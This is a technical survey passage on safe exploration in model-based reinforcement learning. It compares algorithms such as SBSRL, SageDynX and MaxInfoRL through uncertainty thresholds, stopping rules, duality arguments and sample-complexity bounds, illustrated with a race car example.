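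Neural networks add difficulties that the theory leaves out. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied bonuses for agents without safety constraints. In a simple regression test, the uncertainty estimate from an ensemble of ten networks was almost zero in the gaps between groups of training data. A bonus based on such an estimate would be close to zero in places the agent has never visited. They also found that networks can lose the ability to learn because the bonus changes whenever new data arrive. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of the network's units became inactive and exploration stalled. Exploration continued when they regularly moved the exploring networks' weights part of the way back towards random values.

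With these problems fixed, their algorithm, DEVOTE, reached more new states and earned more reward than strong competing methods. A bonus is also easy to add to existing software, since it only changes the reward at each step. Bonuses are therefore a strong practical choice where failure does little harm and someone can try several bonus weights. On a physical machine, testing each weight uses up real episodes, and each of those episodes also has to be safe.

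## Lower limits on uncertainty in place of a bonus

An exploration bonus combines return and information in one score, so someone has to decide how much return a unit of information is worth. SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, keeps the return as its only objective and makes information a requirement. In each episode it looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise J_r(π, μ)
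subject to J_c(π, f⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for i = 1, …, N
and J_s(π, μ) ≥ d_σ

The constraints on J_c test safety in N sampled models, and the constraint on J_s sets a lower limit, d_σ, on uncertainty. The planner calculates the return in the nominal model μ, without optimism about the reward.

### One episode of SBSRL

At the start of each episode, the agent clips its sampled models to the current confidence band and searches for a policy that solves the planning problem. The car then follows that policy for T steps, and the agent uses the T new observations to update μ and σ. This repeats as long as some policy satisfies all the constraints.

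The table uses invented numbers and continues the race car example from the previous section, where the return is 5 for the slow drive, 1 for hard braking on open floor and 8 for the fast line past the tyres. The lower limit on uncertainty is 0.0025.

| Stage | J_s, slow drive | J_s, hard braking | J_s, fast line | Fast line certified | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | Hard braking |
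| After some braking runs | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | yes | Fast line |
| After some fast runs | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | yes | Fast line, limit dropped |

In the first episode, the slow drive has the highest return of the certified policies but is not informative enough. Hard braking is the only certified policy that meets the lower limit on uncertainty, so the agent accepts a return of 1 instead of 5. The agent learns from the braking data how quickly the car stops, and soon the fast line stays within the cost budget in every sampled model.

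The fast line now has the highest return, and its uncertainty exceeds the lower limit. The limit is therefore inactive, and the agent acts exactly as a greedy one would, giving up no return to explore. Vignola and colleagues saw this on the simulated pendulum, where the limit made little difference in the first training episode because the greedy policy was already informative enough.

### When the agent stops exploring

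After some fast runs, no certified policy reaches the lower limit of 0.0025, so the planning problem has no solution. The starting policy always satisfies the safety constraints if the model is well calibrated, so they cannot be the reason. The agent therefore drops the lower limit, solves the rest of the problem and returns the greedy policy. With λ = 200, as in the earlier ten-step example, the nominal model predicts the return of every certified policy to within 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5.

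*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a lower limit with this stopping rule. Its method requires each safe plan to pass through at least one point where the confidence band is wide, under at least one plausible model, whereas SBSRL adds up the uncertainty along the whole trajectory. If the plan relies on a wrong model, the real machine may never reach that point, but its departure from the predicted path also provides information about the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues set the threshold high enough for the agent to learn something in either case.

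SBSRL's stopping rule is hard to meet because it covers every certified policy, even useless ones. If the car can also reverse in circles, as in the previous section, the agent cannot stop until it has learned to predict that too. Reversing has the same return as hard braking, so the planning problem gives the agent no reason to prefer the more useful data from braking.

SageDynX, the reward-seeking algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues, can stop earlier. It calculates the highest return any policy could have in the most favourable plausible model, and compares this with a pessimistic estimate of the best certified policy's return. It stops once the two are close, because further learning cannot improve the return much, even if the model is still poor in places that don't matter for the task. This requires an extra optimisation over policies and plausible models in every round.

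### Why the returned policy is nearly optimal

In theory, the threshold is

d_σ = ε σ_w / (2 G_max T β) = ε / (2λ)

where ε is again the accepted shortfall in return. G_max is the highest possible reward or cost of one step, whichever is larger, so one threshold serves for both. Because β grows as the agent collects data, the threshold slowly falls.

When the agent stops, every certified policy has a J_s below ε/(2λ), so its true return is within ε/2 of the nominal prediction. Its true cost and its cost in each sampled model are also within ε/2 of the nominal cost, so each sampled cost is within ε of the true cost.

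This is not yet enough, because the best policy might not be certified. Consider a policy whose true cost is at most d − ξ, with ξ > ε + Δ_ζ. Suppose one can turn a starting policy into this one by gradually changing its actions, and every policy along the way also has a true cost of at most d − ξ. Vignola and colleagues prove that the agent has certified all the policies on such a path by the time it stops.

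The proof is by contradiction. The path begins at a certified policy, so if some policy on it were not certified, the path would leave the certified set somewhere. At that point there would be two policies, as similar as one likes, of which only one is certified. Similar policies have similar accumulated uncertainty. (The difference is at most a constant times the square root of the largest difference in their actions.) The uncertified policy's J_s is therefore at most a tiny amount above ε/(2λ), and its cost in every sampled model is at most

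d − ξ + ε + a tiny amount ≤ d − Δ_ζ

But a policy with this cost in every sampled model passes the safety test, so it is certified after all.

Now let π* be the best policy that such a path can reach, and let π̂ be the greedy policy that the agent returns. Both are certified, which gives

J_r(π*, f) ≤ J_r(π*, μ) + ε/2
 ≤ J_r(π̂, μ) + ε/2
 ≤ J_r(π̂, f) + ε

The second line holds because π̂ has the highest nominal return of all certified policies. The same step failed with an exploration bonus, where the best policy could remain outside the certified set forever. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes and returns a policy at most ε worse than π*.

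The path appears only in the proof. SBSRL tests each policy directly on the sampled models, so it can certify a very different policy in one step. The theoretical version of ACTSAFE has to reach such a policy through neighbouring policies, which took more than 800 steps in the earlier throttle example.

### Safe policies that the agent cannot reach

The margin ξ limits what the theorem covers. With a cost budget of 1 and ε = 1, ξ would have to exceed 1. Costs are never negative, so no policy could meet the condition, and the theorem would not guarantee optimality. With ε = 0.4 and Δ_ζ = 0.1, the theorem covers policies with a true cost below 0.5, provided a path connects them to a starting policy. The threshold d_σ then falls from 0.0025 to 0.001, so the agent must explore longer.

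Some safe policies, such as the earlier jump over a gap, have no such path. Any gradual change from stopping at the edge to jumping at full speed passes through speeds at which the car crashes, so the safe policies form two separate regions. Prajapat and colleagues conclude that a learner restricted to safe policies cannot discover policies in a region disconnected from the one where it starts.

SBSRL's planning problem does not strictly exclude the jump. The agent would certify the jump if the car happened to succeed in every sampled model, but this would require the model to generalise from driving to flying, which no algorithm can rely on.

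Reducing the margin ξ can connect regions that were separate. If the budget is 1 and the highest true cost of any policy on a path is 0.7, the path qualifies with ξ = 0.2 but not with ξ = 0.5. To reduce ξ, the designer has to choose a smaller ε, which requires more exploration, or a smaller ζ, which requires more sampled models.

### How the limit relates to a bonus

Although the lower limit replaces the exploration bonus in SBSRL, the two are mathematically close. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to move the constraint into the objective with a weight b ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier:

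J_r(π, μ) + b ( J_s(π, μ) − d_σ )

Since b·d_σ is the same for every policy, this objective simply adds an exploration bonus with weight b. If the best safe policy already exceeds the limit, the correct weight is zero. Otherwise, the correct weight is the rate at which the achievable return falls as the limit rises. So the problem determines the weight, which can change from one episode to the next.

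Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as the weighted problem with the best weights. The proof requires a single dynamics model, bounded rewards, policies that may choose actions at random, and at least one policy that meets every constraint by some margin. Under these conditions, varying the limits and varying the weights produce the same trade-off curve.

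This seems to contradict an earlier example, in which a lower limit of 0.5 on J_s selected a policy that no bonus weight would select. Policy A had a return of 10 and a J_s of 0.2, B had 8 and 0.6, and C had 4 and 1.5. The limit selected B because the planner had to pick a single policy. If the planner can choose between policies at random, it can run A in 77 percent of episodes and C in 23 percent, which gives an expected J_s of 0.5 and an expected return of about 8.6, higher than B's 8.

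At a bonus weight of about 4.6, A and C have equal scores, so this mixture is among the best policies for the bonus too. Running A every time scores just as well but leaves J_s at 0.2, so optimising with this weight does not guarantee the mixture.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where every fixed weighting has this problem. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If one site has the highest weight, the agent stays there permanently. If the base has the highest weight, the agent can alternate between the base and one site and ignore the other. If all weights are equal, every behaviour scores the same.

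They solve this by continually adjusting the weights while the agent acts, raising a weight when the agent falls short of the corresponding requirement and lowering it when the agent exceeds it. The agent then switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time. Meeting them on average would suit exploration, because data add up from one episode to the next, but it would not suit safety during learning, because a cautious episode cannot make up for a crash.

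SBSRL does not meet all the conditions for the equivalence, because its theory uses deterministic policies and it evaluates costs in N models instead of one. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equivalence can fail when an agent must satisfy a constraint under the worst of several models. In its counterexample, an agent earns reward in one state but must also visit another, and its attempt to leave succeeds with a probability anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

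The paper's numerical illustration requires a discounted total of 1 from visits to the other state, but no policy can guarantee more than about 0.22. With an achievable requirement of 0.1, the paper's formulas give 1.727 for the constrained problem and 1.755 for the best weighted one, so there is a gap, though it is small in this case. Unlike SBSRL, the paper also takes the worst case for the reward.

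### A bonus with a cap

The Gaussian-process version of SBSRL does not calculate the multiplier. Its planner tries many action sequences, refines the best ones and scores them by

J_r(π, μ) − λ_c Σ max( J_c(π, f⁽ⁱ⁾) − d + Δ_ζ, 0 ) − λ_σ max( d_σ − J_s(π, μ), 0 )

where λ_c and λ_σ are fixed weights. The last term penalises any shortfall from the lower limit. Since

−max( d_σ − J_s, 0 ) = min( J_s, d_σ ) − d_σ

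it has the same effect as an exploration bonus with weight λ_σ that stops growing once J_s reaches d_σ.

The cap makes the weight much easier to choose. Suppose B's return is 9, as in the original comparison of the three policies, and the limit is 0.5. A falls short of the limit by 0.3 and scores 10 − 0.3λ_σ, while B scores 9 and C scores 4. The planner picks B for every λ_σ above about 3.3. With an uncapped bonus, it picked B only for weights between 2.5 and about 5.6, and at higher weights it picked the wasteful policy C.

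*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows more generally that a fixed penalty on the shortfall has the same optimal solutions as the constrained problem if the penalty has a kink at the threshold and its weight is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the shortfall, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Even with a kink, the necessary weight depends on the problem, and a very large weight can make neural network training noisy and the resulting behaviour too conservative.

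The cap also limits how far exploration can compromise safety in this approximate planner, which an uncapped bonus does not. Information can add at most λ_σ d_σ to a plan's score. If a plan exceeds the tightened budget by x in one sampled model, its score falls by λ_c x. The exploration term can therefore outweigh an excess of at most λ_σ d_σ/λ_c, which is only 0.0025 in the race car example if the two weights are equal.

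The stopping rule is less reliable in practice than in theory. The implementation drops the lower limit when it becomes infeasible, but the planner tries only a finite number of action sequences and may miss a suitable one. Exploration may therefore end too early.

### Bonuses that adjust their own weight

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced EIPO, which, like the later SBSRL, uses a constraint to determine how much an agent explores. EIPO lowers the weight of an exploration bonus when exploration is unnecessary and raises it when exploration is needed. Its constraint requires the policy trained with the bonus to earn at least as much task reward as one trained on task reward alone.

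Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, found that this constraint can suppress exploration altogether. In simulated control tasks with a penalty on large actions, EIPO's weight quickly fell to zero and the agent became greedy. Their own method did best on these tasks. It places a lower limit on information and is therefore closer to SBSRL. In each state, the actions that the policy tends to choose must have an average information value of at least some target, where the value of an action is

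Σ ln( 1 + σ_j² / σ_w² )

with the sum running over everything the model predicts. The method adjusts the multiplier of this constraint during training and uses it as the bonus weight.

Sukhija and colleagues could not fix one target for all tasks, because the achievable information depends on the learned model. They instead set the target to the information value of a slowly updated copy of the agent's policy, so the agent must explore at least as much as it did recently. This target adapts to any task, but reaching or missing it does not show how accurate the model is. SBSRL's theoretical threshold is an absolute standard of accuracy, so failure to reach it can certify that the agent has learned enough. Sukhija and colleagues' method also has no safety constraints.

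Other algorithms could use the same certificate. An agent with a bonus and a well-calibrated model could search for the certified policy with the highest J_s and stop once that value is below ε/(2λ). This search would be an extra step for that agent, whereas SBSRL checks the same condition by solving its usual planning problem.

### What safety requires and what learning requires

The safety proof needs Gaussian noise with a known spread, a correct bound B, enough sampled models, and a starting policy that stays within budget by more than Δ_ζ in every initially plausible model. The planner must also return only policies that pass the safety test on every sample. To learn a nearly optimal policy, the agent needs all of this and several further conditions:

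- The initial guess and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous, so they do not change too sharply between similar inputs.
- The cube of the information gain grows more slowly than the number of observations.
- The agent clips its samples after every episode.
- The threshold is d_σ = ε/(2λ).
- The planner finds a policy that meets the lower limit whenever one exists.
- A path of policies with margin ξ connects a starting policy to the policy used for comparison.

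The threshold affects only learning. The safety theorem holds for any sequence of positive thresholds because the lower limit only narrows the choice among policies that have already passed the safety test.

A bad threshold can still ruin learning. If the threshold is 0.02 in the race car example and the car cannot reverse in circles, no certified policy reaches it in the first episode, since hard braking has a J_s of only 0.01. The agent then drops the limit at once and keeps to the slow drive, so its return is 5 instead of 8.

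If the threshold is 0.0001, the slow drive qualifies because its J_s is 0.0002. The agent repeats the drive until the drive's uncertainty has halved, which takes roughly four times as much data on that route, and only then tries hard braking. It eventually finds the fast line, but much later. In tests on the pendulum, Vignola and colleagues likewise found that a threshold that was too high soon made the agent greedy, while a very low one slowed learning.

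In their experiments, keeping the hand-tuned threshold fixed made training more stable than lowering it from episode to episode. They report that performance was not very sensitive to the exact value. A designer still has to choose d_σ, λ_σ and λ_c, although λ_σ only needs to be large enough.

Hand-tuning also weakens the stopping rule. When no certified policy reaches the threshold d_σ, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 2λd_σ. With λ = 200 and d_σ = 0.1, this bound is 40, in a task where the return cannot exceed 10. The rule still determines when the agent stops exploring, but it no longer guarantees that the final policy is good.

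## Exploring without resets

ACTSAFE, SOOPER and SBSRL all learn in episodes, with the system returned to a starting state after each one. An underwater vehicle on a mission or a drone in mid-flight can't be reset this way, so it has to learn in one continuous run, where each experiment begins wherever the last one ended.

### Keeping a way back

In a run without resets, a collision-free state can still make a later collision unavoidable. Suppose the car drives towards the tyres at 2 metres per second, and the data so far put its maximum braking between 2 and 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is then between 0.5 and 1 metre. At 0.8 metres from the tyres, the car has not hit anything, but in some plausible models it can no longer stop in time. This would do no harm if the episode ended there, but without a reset the car has to continue from that state.

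The car must therefore start braking at least 1 metre from the tyres. If braking tests on open floor narrow the range to between 3 and 4, the longest stopping distance falls to 0.67 metres, and the car may approach to within 0.8 metres.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) deals with such traps in problems with finitely many states. A state must be safe, reachable and returnable, meaning that a safe route leads from it back to a known safe set. The method first finds the states from which one action leads back, then those one action further away, and so on. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea to random transitions. The agent can always return without risking a step outside the permitted region, but the number of steps depends on chance.

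*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends safe exploration from finite sets of states to continuous motion. Its algorithm, SageMPC, is given the machine's dynamics but not the locations of obstacles. In tests with a simulated car, the safe set contained every position on certified floor where the car could stand still, so the car could return to the set by braking.

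Some systems cannot go back the way they came. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise. To find where an obstacle begins, the pendulum would have to approach it, and by the time it detected the obstacle, it could not turn back. Their guarantee of full exploration excludes such systems.

SageMPC knows the dynamics, so it can pick a place where it is uncertain about the obstacles and drive exactly there. An agent that is still learning the dynamics cannot be sure of reaching the state it picks. The car may plan to measure its grip in a corner at 3 metres per second, but because it doesn't know its grip, it may arrive at another speed or on another line.

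### Why every run is informative

SageDynX, the later algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues, builds on a simpler procedure that explores without a task. Let w(z) = 2βσ(z) be the full width of the confidence band at a state and action z, in whichever state coordinate it is widest. For each run of H steps, the agent looks for a policy that meets two conditions:

- Under every plausible model and all possible noise, it satisfies the constraints at every step and ends in the safe set.
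- Under at least one plausible model, it passes through a state and action with w ≥ ε_d.

The first condition is pessimistic and stricter than a budget on expected cost, because the car must not touch the tyres at all. The second condition is optimistic and sets a lower limit on uncertainty. Prajapat and colleagues contrast it with an earlier control method that planned exploration for the worst case, so it could provide less informative data when the system was more uncertain.

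The run produces useful data even if the car never reaches the informative state. If the car stays close to the plan, it takes measurements where the model is almost as uncertain as at the planned state. If it strays further from the plan than small errors and noise can explain, it must have passed through a state where the model was poor.

Three tolerances make this precise:

- ε_c is the uncertainty at which a real measurement counts as informative.
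- ε_d is the uncertainty that the plan must reach.
- ε is the margin in the final guarantee, which covers only policies that stay at least ε away from every constraint.

Let d_h be the distance between the planned and real states after h steps, and let η be the largest possible noise in one step. The constant L bounds how much the true dynamics can stretch a small difference between two states in one step, and L_w bounds how quickly w changes between states.

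Suppose the real trajectory never passes through an uncertainty of ε_c or more. At the planned state, w is then below ε_c + L_w d_h. Since the true dynamics and the planning model both lie inside the band, w also limits how far apart their predictions can be. The distance therefore grows by at most

d_{h+1} ≤ (L + L_w) d_h + ε_c + η

Both trajectories start at the same state, so during the run the distance stays below S(ε_c + η), where

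S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)

At the step where the plan reaches ε_d, the real uncertainty is at least ε_d − L_w S(ε_c + η). Prajapat and colleagues choose

ε_d = ε_c + L_w S (ε_c + η)

which makes the real uncertainty at that step at least ε_c. This contradicts the assumption, so every run yields at least one informative measurement. (The main text of the paper gives S in powers of L alone, but the proof needs L + L_w.)

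SageMPC needs only one tolerance, because a machine with known dynamics measures exactly where it planned to.

### What the tolerances amount to

For a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, the procedure must stop, because the agent can make only a finite number of informative measurements before the uncertainty is too low for another. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine satisfies its constraints throughout the run. They also prove that by the end the agent has certified every policy that has margin ε and is connected to the certified set by a continuous path of such policies. The certified version of a policy may need a few extra steps at the start to move the machine through the safe set to the right starting point.

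The margin ε can be much larger than ε_c. Without noise, and if the policy's actions change no faster than the state does, the formula requires ε to exceed 4Sε_d. For a ten-step plan with L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and everything measured in metres, S is about 15.9. If a measurement counts as informative when the uncertainty is at least 1 centimetre, ε_d is about 2.6 centimetres and ε must exceed about 1.65 metres.

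With L = 1.5 instead, S is about 182 and ε about 139 metres, which is useless for a small car. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the plan's length when L is above 1. These tolerances determine how much the agent is guaranteed to learn, but the safety proof does not use them.

### Exploring only what the task needs

SageDynX adds a reward and stops once an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the best return are close. Each estimate comes from its own planning problem:

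- The optimistic problem chooses a starting point in the safe set, a plausible model and a policy together, so as to maximise the return. The policy has to be safe, with margin ε, only in the chosen model.
- The pessimistic problem considers only policies that are safe in every plausible model. It takes the return in the nominal model and subtracts a bound on how much the model's errors could reduce it.

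The optimistic value is at least as high as the best return that any safe policy with margin ε can achieve. The pessimistic value is no higher than the true return of a policy the agent could run now. Suppose the optimistic value is 10, the pessimistic value is 6, and the designer accepts a gap of 1. The gap is 4, so the agent keeps exploring. If new data lower the optimistic value to 8.5 and raise the pessimistic value to 7.8, the agent stops, because further exploration could improve the return by at most 0.7.

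Solving both problems takes time, but the agent can reduce this by checking the gap only occasionally. Alternatively, it could stop exploring once the uncertainty is below ε_d everywhere along the optimistic trajectory. It then wouldn't need to solve the pessimistic problem, but it might need more data.

While the gap is too large, the agent plans its next experiment from wherever it is:

maximise score(π) − Mν
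subject to w ≥ ε_d − ν at some step, and ν ≥ 0

The policy must again be safe and able to return under every plausible model. The designer can choose the score, for example closeness to the optimistic trajectory, which directs exploration towards the task. M is a large constant, and ν is a slack variable that measures how far the plan falls short of the required uncertainty. If ε_d is 0.026 and the most uncertain state the car can visit and still return from has w = 0.020, then ν is 0.006, and the problem would have no solution without the slack variable.

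If ν is zero, the car follows the plan until it makes an informative measurement. It then updates the model and plans again from its current state, without first returning to the safe set. This is safe because the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe set. New data only rule out models, so a plan that was safe under all the earlier models is safe under those that remain. Once in the safe set, the car can stay there for as long as necessary, so the planner always has at least one safe plan.

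If ν is positive, the car completes its last safe plan, returns to the safe set and looks for an informative plan that starts there. Prajapat and colleagues prove that such a plan exists whenever the stopping test has failed. They include this step for the proof and report that it is rarely needed in practice.

SageMPC already used the same slack variable and replanning. In its tests, a simulated robot explored ten random environments four times each and finished sooner when it replanned immediately than when it returned after every measurement.

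When SageDynX stops, the machine goes back to the safe set, moves to the starting point of the best pessimistic policy and runs that policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, SageDynX satisfies the constraints at all times, stops after a finite number of model updates and ends with a return within a fixed multiple of ε of the best return among connected policies that keep the margin ε. In the worst case, it has to learn as much as the procedure without a task.

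### Tests on a drone and a racing car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on two simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each. In one, a drone with a six-dimensional state had to follow a heart-shaped path in simulated wind. In the other, a car with a four-dimensional state had to follow a reference path around an elliptical track while staying on the track.

The experiments compared SageDynX with two alternatives. One planned from the initial data alone, without learning. The other explored first and pursued the reward afterwards, like the ACTSAFE algorithm of As and colleagues but without resets. The measure for each method was the machine's distance from the position of an agent that knew the true dynamics, added up over time.

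This cumulative regret was about ten times lower for SageDynX than for either alternative on both tasks. SageDynX first left the best path to collect data, then came close to it. The planner without learning soon failed to track the drone's path. The two-stage method improved only after its exploration stage, which lasted 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. The researchers observed no constraint violations by SageDynX on either task.

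The size of the advantage depends partly on how long the two-stage method explored. The reference path for the car has 500 steps, so the method explored for the equivalent of two laps before pursuing the reward. A shorter first stage might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also did not include an exploration bonus.

Vignola and colleagues object that planners of this type must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which takes significant computation, whereas SBSRL works in episodes. For the simulated car, computing one sequence of commands took 32.0 ± 7.7 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, which was fast enough for real-time control at the car's time step of 60 milliseconds.

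To reach this speed, the implementation checked safety on 15 sampled models instead of all plausible ones. When models are sampled, the theory requires a safety margin, as in SBSRL, but the experiments did not use one. The researchers instead adjusted the number of samples until the predictions covered the possible outcomes well. The absence of violations is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

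The learned models were also fairly simple. The car's model combined nine fixed functions with unknown weights, and the drone's combined 21. A few measurements can determine much of such a model, so learning may take longer on a machine whose dynamics have an unknown form. In a smaller test, a pendulum had to avoid a wall and stay below a speed limit. This test used a Gaussian process with a general kernel and 50 sampled models, and SageDynX again had much lower regret than planning without learning.

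### Limits of the guarantees

The theory assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound, which rules out the Gaussian noise assumed in SBSRL's theory. Planning for the largest possible disturbance at every step may also be too cautious, and Prajapat and colleagues suggest a weaker, probabilistic form of safety instead. Noise also limits learning. In the ten-step example with L = 1, noise of up to 1 millimetre per step keeps ε above about 12.5 centimetres, however small ε_c is.

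Safety holds for the whole run, but the return guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps. In the car experiment, the planner looked 31 steps ahead, or less than two seconds. A policy can be nearly optimal over that time and still leave the car badly placed for the next corner.

The agent must also start in a known safe set and be able to steer between any two states in it within a fixed time. For the guarantee on reward, it must already know the dynamics there to within ε_c for every possible action, because otherwise it might not reach the starting point of its final policy. For example, if the safe set consists of states where the car is stationary, the agent must know in advance what one step of full throttle does. The safe set may grow during learning, but only into regions where the model is already this accurate. The procedure that explores without a task does not need this accuracy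 in advance.

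## Learning efficiency in theory and in tests

A safe algorithm can still take too long to learn anything useful. SBSRL explores only while some certified policy is informative enough, meaning its uncertainty meets a set minimum, and each episode leaves less information to collect. Vignola and colleagues use these two properties to bound the number of episodes before exploration stops.

### Why exploration must end

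An observation at an input where the model's standard deviation is σ provides

½ ln(1 + σ²/σ_w²)

nats of information (a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm). With σ_w = 0.1 and σ = 1, the first observation provides about 2.3 nats. A second one at the same input provides only 0.34, because σ has already fallen to about 0.1. The information gain γ is the most that a given number of observations can provide, wherever the agent makes them.

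This limits the total uncertainty the agent can encounter. As long as σ is at most 1, σ² is at most 0.43 times the information from the observation, so the squared uncertainties along the whole run add up to at most 0.43γ for each state coordinate. This limit holds for a model updated after every step. SBSRL updates its model only after each episode, so the same uncertainty can count several times, and the limit in the proof is T times as large.

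Now suppose that the real trajectory of every episode has an accumulated uncertainty of at least u. The squares add up to the least when u is spread evenly over the T steps, so each episode contributes at least u²/T. After n episodes the total is at least nu²/T, which gives

n ≤ constant × T² γ / u²

The planner enforces the threshold d_σ only in simulation, but the real accumulated uncertainty is at least d_σ/(1 + λ_s), as shown earlier. Both λ_s and the λ in d_σ = ε/(2λ) are proportional to Tβ, so u is roughly proportional to ε/(T²β²). Substituting this gives

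n ≤ constant × T⁶ β⁴ γ / ε²

Since β² grows in proportion to γ, the number of episodes is of order γ³/ε². The threshold applies to expected uncertainty, and real runs may by chance contain less, but the proof allows for this without changing the rate. Although γ also grows with n, the inequality must eventually fail if γ³ grows more slowly than n, and the agent must have stopped exploring by then.

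The theorem's constant includes T⁶, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by about 64. For the earlier ten-step example with ε = 1, β = 2, a single state coordinate, δ = 0.05 and γ = 10, the last inequality of the proof gives an upper bound of about ten trillion episodes. The proof shows that exploration ends, but its constants are far too large to predict when.

### How fast the information gain grows

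The growth of γ depends on how far the kernel generalises. If all inputs were perfectly similar, a thousand observations would provide only 5.8 nats in the example above. If no two inputs were similar, each new input would provide 2.3 nats, or about 2,300 in total for a thousand observations. The agent could then keep learning new things forever, and the counting argument would fail.

Common kernels lie between these extremes. For N observations of a function with D inputs, the standard bounds on a bounded domain are as follows, where ν is the smoothness of a Matérn kernel:

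| Kernel | Growth of γ |
|---|---|
| Linear | D ln N |
| Squared-exponential | (ln N)^(D+1) |
| Matérn | N^(D/(2ν+D)), apart from logarithmic factors |

With these bounds, linear and squared-exponential kernels always meet SBSRL's condition on γ³, but a Matérn kernel meets it only if ν is greater than D, the number of inputs. A pendulum has three inputs (angle, speed and motor torque), so ν must exceed 3, which rules out the common choices of 1.5 and 2.5. The race car has nine inputs, so ν must exceed 9. Vignola and colleagues note that the state space may be unbounded if the kernel first maps the inputs smoothly into a bounded region.

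### Four rates that measure different things

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors outside γ. E is the number of steps by which ACTSAFE expands its safe policy set, and ε_c is the uncertainty at which SageDynX counts a measurement as informative.

| Algorithm | Rate | What it limits | Policy used for comparison | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSRL | γ³/ε² | Episodes before exploration stops | Best policy connected to a safe start, with margin ξ | Expected cost, every episode |
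| ACTSAFE | (E + 1) T⁶ γ³/ε² | Episodes of exploration without reward | Best policy reachable in E expansion steps, with margin ε | Expected cost, every episode |
| SageDynX | γ²/ε_c² | Model updates in a single run without resets | Best connected policy, with margin ε | Every step |
| SOOPER | γ^(7/2) √n | Total shortfall in return over n episodes | Best safe policy | Expected discounted cost, every episode |

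SBSRL and ACTSAFE are the easiest to compare. In ACTSAFE's theorem, T⁶ appears explicitly, and β⁴γ again becomes γ³. The main difference is ACTSAFE's factor E + 1. In the earlier throttle example, which takes 800 or more steps, this factor would multiply the bound by more than 800. SBSRL doesn't need these steps. Its guarantee may require an enormous number of sampled models, but they add computing time, not episodes.

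SageDynX's bound has a lower power of γ because its proof counts real measurements with an uncertainty of at least ε_c, and so avoids converting simulated uncertainty into real uncertainty. But ε_c can be much smaller than the margin ε. In the earlier noise-free example with L = 1, an ε_c of 1 centimetre required an ε of about 1.65 metres, which makes γ²/ε_c² about 27,000 times as large as γ²/ε². With L = 1.5, the ratio between them is about 190 million.

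Prajapat and colleagues attribute this exponential dependence on the planning horizon to their assumptions. Kakade and colleagues got a polynomial dependence by assuming Gaussian noise and a bound on the average squared cost that holds under every policy. For linear dynamics with quadratic costs, a stabilising policy is sufficient for that bound, and this corresponds to L below 1 in suitably scaled coordinates. In that case, the analysis of SageDynX also gives a polynomial dependence.

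The symbols also have different meanings. In SBSRL, ε is a shortfall in return and γ covers one state coordinate. In SageDynX, ε is a distance from the constraints and γ covers all state coordinates together. SageDynX requires bounded noise, while the other three analyses use Gaussian noise. A lower power of γ therefore does not mean that SageDynX would learn a given task faster.

Wendl and colleagues proved a bound for SOOPER that includes the reward lost during exploration. The bound grows more slowly than n only if γ grows slowly enough. For a Matérn kernel, this would require ν to exceed 3D, which is 9 for the pendulum. Under the bound, reducing the average shortfall to ε takes about γ⁷/ε² episodes.

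A bound on the length of exploration also implies a bound on cumulative regret. Suppose SBSRL explores for γ³/ε² episodes, losing as much as possible in each, and then runs a policy with shortfall ε for the rest of the n episodes. Choosing ε to balance the two losses gives a total regret of order γn^(2/3), measured against the best policy SBSRL can reach. SOOPER's bound of γ^(7/2)√n grows more slowly for fixed γ, but with γ = 10 and all other constants equal to 1, it becomes smaller only after 10¹⁵ episodes.

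### How many samples any algorithm needs

A slow rate may mean that the algorithm is inefficient or that the problem is hard. Prajapat and colleagues address this with a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs to guarantee a nearly optimal return.

They consider a system in which the next state depends only on the action, x₁ = f(a) + noise, and the reward is the state itself. Choosing an action then gives a noisy reading of its reward, as in a bandit problem. Any algorithm that learns the dynamics well enough for a nearly optimal return would also solve the bandit problem, so known lower bounds for bandits apply. For small ε, the number of samples must be at least of order

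(σ_w²/ε²) (ln(B/ε))^(m/2) for the squared-exponential kernel
(σ_w²/ε²) (B/ε)^(m/ν) for Matérn kernels

where m is the number of state coordinates and B is the bound on the norm of the dynamics. For the squared-exponential kernel, SageDynX needs at most about (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2m) samples. The dependence on 1/ε² matches, but the exponent of the logarithm is four times as large. With ε = 0.01 and other constants ignored, the gap is a factor of about 100 for two coordinates, 9,500 for four and 9 million for seven. "Up to logarithmic factors" can therefore hide a large difference for a system like the race car.

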